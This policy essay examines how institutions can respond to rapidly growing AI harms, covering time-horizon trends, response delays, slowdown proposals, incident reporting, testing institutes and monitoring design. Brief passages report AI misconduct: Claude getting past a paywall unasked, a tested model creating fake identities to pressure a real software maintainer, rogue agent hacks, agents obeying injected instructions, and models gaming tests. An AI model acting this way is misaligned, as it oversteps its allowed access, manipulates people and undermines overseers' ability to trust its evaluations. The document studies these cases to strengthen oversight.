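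The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in how long the tasks take people, since METR had estimated some of these times from very few attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Today's models are past that range, so it can't explain their recent progress.

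Test performance may also be a poor guide to how well AI does ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based estimates of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put performance in real work about 18 months behind performance on tests. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, so the gap is widening.

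Most importantly, a time horizon does not measure harm. Harm depends on who uses a model, which safeguards its developer has added and how well potential victims defend themselves. A model can write a convincing scam message in seconds, while a model that spends a week improving a company's accounting software may hurt nobody. A small improvement in a model can also cause a large increase in harm. A model that completes nine of the ten steps in a cyberattack may be almost useless to an amateur, but a slightly better model may complete all ten.

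### Why a late response can fail

Suppose, all the same, that some harm from AI does grow exponentially. Control theory, the mathematics of keeping systems stable, has a standard result about correcting such a process after a delay. Let *x* be the amount by which harm exceeds the level a society will accept. Left alone, *x* grows at a rate *a*. An institution pushes it down with strength *b*, but the push depends on how large the harm was *d* months ago, because it takes that long to notice the harm, decide what to do and do it. Then:

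x′(t) = a x(t) − b x(t − d)

If there is no delay, any response works as long as its strength *b* is greater than the harm's growth rate *a*. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) shows that no response works, however strong, once the delay *d* reaches 1/*a*. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ *a*, so 1/*a* is about 1.44 doubling times. For a harm that doubles every 3.6 months, the limit is 5.2 months.

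Balancing a stick on the palm is a similar problem. Most people can do it with a broom, but a pencil falls before the hand can react, and a stronger arm would not help.

The limit arises because the institution works from old figures. Suppose the harm rises by a small fraction *r* each month. Figures that are *d* months old understate it by a fraction of about *r* × *d*. A response with *b* equal to *a* would cancel the growth if the figures were current, but with old figures it falls short by *a* × *r* × *d*. If *d* is 1/*a*, the shortfall is *r*, so the harm keeps rising at the same rate. With a longer delay, the harm accelerates.

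The obvious remedy is to respond more strongly, but a stronger response tolerates less delay. The formula that Kunisch and Rodrigues use gives these limits for a harm that doubles every 3.6 months:

| Strength of response (*b* ÷ *a*) | Longest delay at which it still works |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9 months |
| 1.5 | 3.9 months |
| 2 | 3.1 months |
| 4 | 1.8 months |
| 10 | 0.8 months |

A strong response fails because it continues after the problem is solved. Suppose the harm has been 100 units for three months when an institution starts a response of strength 4, using figures that are three months old. The harm falls to its acceptable level after about a month and a half. The figures still show 100 units for another month and a half, so the institution keeps cutting at full strength, and by month five *x* is about −270. Officials have restricted the technology far more than the problem justified.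 When the figures show the drop, officials will relax the restrictions too much, and each swing will be larger than the last.

This is an illustration, and its assumptions are crude. The equation assumes that overregulation feeds on itself, which may not be true. It also assumes that protections remove a share of the harm each month, but many real ones, such as vaccines and software patches, lower the growth rate instead. No evidence shows that harm from AI doubles every 3.6 months. If it doubled once a year, the limit would be about 17 months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, some harms will grow even more slowly than that.

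The equation is useful mainly for checking whether an institution is anywhere near fast enough. The quickest new law among the historical cases, the American drug act of 1938, took eight months. The Food and Drug Administration recovered most of the poisonous elixir much sooner, using powers it already had. If a harm doubles every few months, a legislature that starts after the harm appears will probably be too late, so whoever responds will need to have the powers already.

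### Acting on forecasts

An institution that cannot shorten its delay can plan for the harm it expects when its response takes effect. Kunisch and Rodrigues's controller does this by estimating the current state from its sensors, predicting the state one delay ahead, including the effects of actions already under way, and responding to that prediction. For example, if a harm now at 100 units will double in the 3.6 months a countermeasure takes to work, officials should prepare for 200 units, less whatever their earlier measures will have removed by then. If the forecast is accurate, the response matches the harm when it takes effect, and the delay is no longer limited to 1.44 doubling times.

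But forecasting does nothing about growth before the first response takes effect. An institution that takes 18 months to start faces a 32-fold increase on the day it opens, unless it began before there was much harm to measure. New York's fire insurers began that early with their wiring rules of 1881.

Forecasts also get worse quickly as the delay gets longer. Suppose the true doubling time is within 10% of 3.6 months, about as much as it moved in ErnestScribbler's tests. A forecast 3.6 months ahead would be quite good, since true growth would be between 1.9-fold and 2.2-fold. Over 18 months, growth could be anywhere from 23-fold to 47-fold, even if the trend continues. Forecasting therefore helps most if the institution is already fairly fast. A slow one must either commit to a large response on weak evidence or wait and act late.

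### The time before a capability spreads

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and later becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to use. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner introduced the term *adaptation buffer* for the time in between. She argued that trying to permanently limit who has a capability is likely to fail, but that society can use this time to prepare.

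The lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough estimate of the buffer. By late 2026 the best of them came from Chinese companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". This suggests a buffer of at most six months to a year.

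The true buffer could be longer, because some Chinese companies do not publish their best models and very large models need expensive hardware, though people can rent it. It could also be much shorter, because it would end the day someone published a model's stolen weights. Companies also use new models internally before they release them, so part of the buffer may already have passed by the time the public learns of a capability.

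Six months to a year is long enough to patch widely used software, warn hospitals, or let defenders try a new model before criminals have anything like it, but too short to build an institution from nothing. If work on an institution began the day a capability first appeared and took 18 months, the institution would open at least six months after almost anyone could use that capability. Defenders with access to the best models do have a continuing advantage. At the current doubling time, those models' horizons grow between 3-fold and 10-fold during the buffer, so these defenders can use far better tools than attackers who rely on open models.

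### Slowing the technology down

The alternative is to lengthen the doubling time. If harm grew in step with time horizons, an institution with an 18-month delay could keep up only if the doubling time were at least 12.5 months, which would mean slowing AI to less than a third of its present speed. For a law that takes three years, the doubling time would have to be 25 months, and AI would have to slow to about a seventh of its present speed.

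Some people in the industry now want a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The same month, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

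That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made a more moderate proposal for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. After training a significantly stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent models from designing their successors, which then design theirs, without people understanding the results. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might get ahead.

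Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

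The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although it thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the research that leads to each new model. The project estimates that if Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A 60-to-90-day wait under Amodei's proposed law would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

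These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, and the project that built it wants a much larger slowdown. Still, only a large error would change the practical conclusion that an extra 3.5 to 5 months would help a body that already exists but not one that needs 18 months to start. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be a very substantial sacrifice for Anthropic, even if society gains only a few days.

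In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models why a single company achieves so little by slowing down alone. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research on stronger models. A company that slows down bears the whole risk of losing the race but shares the gain in safety with everyone else. Competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

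Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the results are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing how severe an effective rule might have to be. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so cutting research's share from 50% to 25% delays the outcome only from 18 months to 22. By Gan's formula, extending the period to 69 months requires cutting the share to about 0.06%. That would come close to the pause that Amodei rejects. The model also leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI.

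Gan also finds that companies would slow down to the common pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, since none could get ahead. But publishing everything would also largely remove the adaptation buffer, because criminals and foreign rivals would learn of each discovery on the same day. Audits would not slow the race. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such an accord may lower risk by improving safety work, but each company still gains as much from going faster.

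A common rule that binds only American companies is also limited by their lead over China. If that lead is 6 to 12 months, they can't slow down for years without losing it. Lifland therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei's earlier plan also included coordinating with China and controlling exports to it. Which of them is right depends partly on how long the safety research would take. Lifland doubts researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, while Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

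David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to a December 2026 Axios article, *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The suspicion is reasonable, because leading companies can easily pay for assessments and evaluators that a new competitor might struggle to afford. But other parts of the plan would restrict the leaders most. A waiting period on the strongest models would mainly affect the companies that have them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as wanting companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new law, and states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter ones. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress kept the assessments but dropped the waiting period and the liability.

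Competition law makes a voluntary slowdown difficult. When competitors agree to hold back a product, customers usually suffer, so courts and regulators are suspicious of such agreements. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that the companies could discuss safety, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce that November, most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

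If Gan is right, the companies need a common limit, but competition law makes it risky for them to agree on one. A limit set by statute would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. However, passing a statute takes time, and the purpose of the slowdown was to provide more time.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

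Slowing AI down delays its benefits. Economists disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile, mostly because they make different assumptions about how society discovers harm.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that society learns about a technology's risks over time. In its model, some businesses cannot give up the technology after adopting it, even if it turns out to be dangerous. It is then best for adoption to start slowly and speed up as long as no evidence of danger appears. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Faster improvement makes the technology more valuable, but it also increases the damage from depending on it if it proves harmful.

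Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, makes the opposite assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), where regulators learn about harms only when people use AI in the real world. They learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption brings both the benefits and evidence of harm sooner. The argument for faster adoption is stronger if people can stop using the technology when it proves harmful. But his earlier article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), recommends small-scale trials rather than a single huge experiment, so that harms are revealed while it is still possible to limit the damage.

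Each assumption fits some of AI's risks. Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use, which supports Gans. A school that tries an AI tutor can stop using it next term. But nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public, and people already know that an engineered epidemic would be bad. Laboratory research can reveal some dangers before a technology is widely adopted, as it did for recombinant DNA. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for reversible uses whose harms researchers can't reproduce in a laboratory, and weakest for capabilities that one misuse could turn into a disaster.

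In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise in which a regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would either release the system or withdraw it. They argue that taxing AI for its expected harm works less well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what a developer believes.

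Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. A company decides how widely to use a technology and can never reduce that use. It may know more about the dangers than the regulator and care less about harm to other people. The best policy in their model is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much use of the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might cap a medical chatbot at 10,000 patients for six months. If their records showed no unusual harm, it would raise the cap to 100,000. If the chatbot might cause problems that take a year to appear, the regulator would keep the cap at 10,000 until the year was over, even if the early results were good.

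The speed limit works even if the company has private information. A company that stays below it probably has or expects bad news, and since the company is more willing than society to take the risk, society should welcome its caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy does better in the worst case. They also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never later want to abandon. The result still holds when a slower pace also gives society time to build institutions and develop countermeasures.

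The proof assumes that the regulator can measure how widely a company is using the technology and can enforce the cap. This is plausible for a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, but not for a model that people have downloaded. The regulator also has to collect evidence as use grows. Without patients' records, it would have no more reason to raise the cap after six months than on the first day.

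## Building monitoring that gives early warning

A regulator can raise the cap on a medical chatbot after six safe months only if somebody has collected patients' records throughout that time. Other rules that adjust to evidence also need data, so monitoring has to start before those rules take effect. Whoever builds the monitoring has to decide what to watch, who must report, how soon and to whom, and how to protect the people who report.

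### What to watch

Signs of a danger appear at different stages. Suppose a laboratory test shows that a new model can find flaws in banking software, a sign about capabilities. Some weeks later, the developer's records show people asking the model to attack banks, a sign about use. Then a bank loses money in an incident, and eventually fraud losses rise across the country, an effect on society. The early signs leave more time to act, but they are weaker evidence of harm, because most people who can find flaws in software want to fix them. By the time national fraud figures rise, the harm is clear, but there is little time left to prevent it.

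*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies track how long AI models can work unaided, which tools they can use and how reliable they are in each field. It also recommends that officials review incidents and near misses every three or six months. The framework is untested, and six months may be too long because, at the current doubling time, the length of task that models can complete more than triples in that period.

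Capability tests also miss how a model behaves with new people. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending machine in the company's office. It lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Months later an improved version did much better there, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers wrote before AI agents were in wide use, assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. They conclude that occasional checks are not enough for agents, and that regulators need ways to watch them at work and step in. Continuous monitoring of what people do with AI would also give officials a good deal of power over them.

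News reports are a cheap way to notice how technology is affecting society. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has used them to track AI incidents, and found growing coverage of fake images, child safety and fraud. But as Xavier points out, coverage depends on public interest as well as the amount of harm. A rise in articles about AI scams is therefore a good reason to check bank records, which are a much better measure of fraud.

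### A reporting system that people trust

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

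NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes the system that followed, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to hear about such near misses, but pilots have good reason to keep quiet because the FAA can fine them and suspend their licences. The FAA therefore agreed to pay for a reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

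Anyone can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and most reports come from pilots, cabin crew, air traffic controllers and mechanics. They can report a problem even if it caused no serious harm. An analyst with experience in the relevant branch of aviation reads each report and removes anything that could identify the sender. NASA then puts the most useful reports in a public database, prints extracts in a monthly newsletter, and alerts whoever can fix the hazard, such as an airport with confusing runway signs.

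The FAA's rules forbid it to use these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from radar, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided that the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. This limited immunity rewards pilots for reporting promptly without protecting those who were reckless.

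ASRS usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received more than 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, slightly more than half from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. Most of the work is therefore reading reports that lead to no alert.

NASA says the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation and other distractions during critical stages of a flight. It also says that an automatic collision-warning system originated partly from ASRS, and that the reports helped develop the training that teaches crews to question each other's decisions. NASA makes these claims in its own anniversary newsletter, where it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS prevented. But other countries have copied ASRS, and so have railways,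 hospitals and fire services.

Voluntary reports cannot measure total danger, because the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to write them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a smaller scheme for charter and business flights, judged its own data good for showing where risk is concentrated, but not for measuring "how much actual risk has changed" (ACSF, 2026).

Copying ASRS for AI would be harder than copying it for railways. Pilots may die in the accidents they fail to prevent, but an engineer who ignores a model's odd behaviour usually does not face that risk. Removing names from reports also protects people less when only a few companies build frontier models. If a report describes an unusual training method, a rival might recognise the company, and the company might recognise the team. An AI version would need to publish fewer details or wait longer before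 publishing, and either would make it less useful to other companies.

### A fast measure that went wrong

Reporting systems depend on people noticing a problem and taking the trouble to describe it. An alternative is a measure that updates automatically. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans had flu. Its estimates took about a day, while the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which came from doctors' reports, were a week or two old when published.

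Google's engineers built their flu-tracking system by comparing 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points on past flu and keeping the terms that fitted best. With so many terms, some will fit by chance. Searches about high school basketball rise and fall with flu because both happen in winter. The engineers removed terms like that, but the system still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic at first, because the pandemic began outside the normal flu season.

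*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. The system overestimated flu by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and at one point the following winter its figure was more than double the CDC's. This may be partly because Google had begun suggesting further searches to its users, so a person with a cough could end up searching for flu treatments because Google had suggested them.

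Lazer and colleagues found that the CDC's delayed reports from doctors predicted flu levels better than Google Flu Trends, which relied on searches. Forecasts from the CDC data alone had an average error of 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two cut the error to 0.232, so the searches were useful, but only when someone kept correcting them against the doctors' reports. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

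The same could easily happen to a measure of AI misuse. Suppose a regulator counts how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. If the developer makes the chatbot stricter, refusals go up even though users' behaviour hasn't changed. If users learn to disguise their requests, refusals go down while misuse grows. To know which had happened, the regulator would need a slower and more reliable check, such as carefully reading a few hundred randomly chosen conversations every month.

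### Incident reporting for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers must also send the office regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise know little about. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting. New York's law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

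In Europe, a voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Its deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. Developers have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious breach of cybersecurity, such as the theft of a model's weights, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report can be brief, because the developer has to send updates and then a final report. This is a sensible way to deal with the main drawback of short deadlines, which is that developers know little about an incident so soon after it happens.

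| | Aviation (ASRS) | California (SB 53) | European code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, voluntarily | Frontier developers, by law; the public may report too | Developers of the most capable models that sign the code |
| What | Any safety problem, including near misses | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| How soon | Within 10 days to qualify for immunity | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
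| To whom | NASA | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Protection | No names; limited immunity from the regulator | Reports exempt from public-records requests; employers may not punish staff who assess these risks for raising concerns | Confidentiality rules; EU whistleblower law |

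The AI rules differ most from ASRS in what people have to report. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury. It must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many near misses fall outside both requirements. For example, in 2026, AI agents were central to a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, considers this a mistake. OpenAI has asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, August 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

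Smaller episodes can be just as informative. Anthropic has confirmed that Claude, while working on an internal statistics project, got past a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. It did not reach any individual voter's records. In aviation, a pilot would report this kind of event to NASA, and another airline might recognise it. Under the AI laws, other developers will hear of such an event only if the company or a journalist chooses to publish it.

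The protections also have different purposes. ASRS protects people from the regulator when they have made a mistake. SB 53 protects certain employees from their employer, but gives no immunity to a company that reports an incident. There is a good argument for withholding immunity, because a large company could use it to escape responsibility for serious harm. But without it, a company's lawyers have a reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly. A voluntary channel for near misses, run by a body that cannot fine anyone, could exist alongside the compulsory one and would avoid much of this conflict.

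Nobody outside the government yet knows how many incidents developers have reported in California. The Office of Emergency Services is due to give the legislature its first annual report on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Government testing institutes

Governments also test AI models to find dangers before they show up in incident reports. Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest government body of this kind, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and tries to defeat their safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute's testers also got around the safeguards of every system they tried, although the best safeguards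 took far longer to defeat than before.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running the American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. Evaluators can do this kind of testing without DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download its models. Testing an unreleased model generally requires the developer's cooperation. Neither institute began with the legal power to demand access, and each has relied largely on agreements with developers.

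Tests can cause incidents. During a test by the British institute, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of harm outside the test. The episode gave an early warning of how a capable agent might manipulate people, but it involved a member of the public who had not agreed to take part.

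### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers see a finished model for a limited time. They see much less of how a company trains its models and uses them internally, or of how quickly the next one is improving. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six employees of the evaluator METR access similar to its own staff's, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

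OpenAI announced a similar arrangement that November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may do more damage than a redaction, because everyone could already have the capability by the time the warning is published.

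METR's assessment of whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows what such access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Their main measure, an index combining scores from many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's contribution to research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

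METR's estimate depends on its method. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. Most of the tests also had clear answers, unlike much real research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

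Inside access mattered to the result because Anthropic's unreleased models made it much harder to argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at publicly released models could make that argument. METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes their result more credible than if it had confirmed their forecast.

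The public can check very little of this because of Anthropic's redactions, which METR had the right to disclose. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since publishing a better training method could shorten everybody's time to prepare. But the redactions also let the company decide which evidence about itself other people may see. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

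Even with these limits, METR could correct the company's own account. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the private version, the company was less certain and called it plausible that the speed-up was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. People who read only the public report could not have known how close the company was to that threshold.

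A small group of evaluators does much of this work. METR has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also lists a partnership with Britain's AI Security Institute and technical assistance to the European AI Office. This spreads scarce expertise, but a blind spot in METR's methods could affect several monitoring bodies that appear to be independent.

### False alarms and staffing

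Much of the monitoring of AI use has to be automatic, because people have too many conversations with chatbots for anyone to read them all. But when a detector looks for rare events, most of its alarms can be false even if it is highly accurate.

Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 shows a harmful pattern, such as someone trying to make a nerve agent. A detector catches 99% of these conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 in 100 alarms is real.

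If the service handles 10 million conversations a day and a person needs 10 minutes to check an alarm, checking all the alarms takes about 1,680 hours a day. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the work requires 280 reviewers. A company or agency that hires 28 will check a tenth of the alarms and, if it picks them at random, find about 10 of the 99 real cases.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than making the detector more sensitive, because even a detector that missed nothing would catch only one more case. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, it would raise about 1,100 alarms, of which 1 in 11 would be real, and 31 reviewers could read them all.

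Another option is to run a second automatic check on everything the detector flags. Suppose it keeps 95% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 94 real cases and 100 false alarms, which six people could read in a day. But the second check has to make different mistakes from the first. If both are AI models that flag the same harmless chemistry homework, most of the 10,000 false alarms will remain.

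The second check discards five real cases, but reviewers may catch a larger share of the rest. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of conversations missed real cases at the same rates, they would recognise about 69 of the 99 among the 10,099 alarms, but about 87 of the 94 in the shorter list. Reading differs from searching a picture, so the exact numbers may not carry over. Airports counter the problem by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers how many weapons they miss.

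Reviewers' skills matter as well as their number. A contractor can dismiss most false alarms after a few weeks' training, but telling a chemistry student from a poisoner may take a chemist. Having general reviewers pass a few difficult cases to chemists is usually cheaper than having chemists read everything. ASRS similarly uses specialists for each branch of aviation. Reviewers also need to know what they may do about a real case. When 99 out of 100 alarms are false, an alarm may justify a closer look, but it does not justify closing someone's account, let alone calling the police.

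### How monitoring fails

Falling numbers of reports can be a sign of under-reporting. The Air Charter Safety Foundation saw reports of regulatory violations fall during 2025. AIN (2025) reported that the cause could have been better flying, the season or lower participation. Lower participation seemed more likely, because the Aviation Safety Reporting System was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. Comparing two reporting channels like this is an easy test. The foundation also said in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* that it will watch for "reporting fatigue". If California's first annual report on AI incidents contains very few, officials should compare it with news stories, employees' complaints and the findings of embedded evaluators before they conclude that little went wrong.

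Measures also become less useful over time. Once models get nearly every question on a test right, the test can no longer show improvement, and METR noted that this was increasingly true of Anthropic's tests. Developers may also train models, deliberately or not, to do well on the measure itself. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game the existing tests. Surveys can be unreliable too. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence about automated research, and judged that its small sample and question framing made it almost useless for estimating the overall risk. A monitoring body therefore has to keep replacing its tests, and to run the old and new ones side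 by side for a while so that it can still see the trend.

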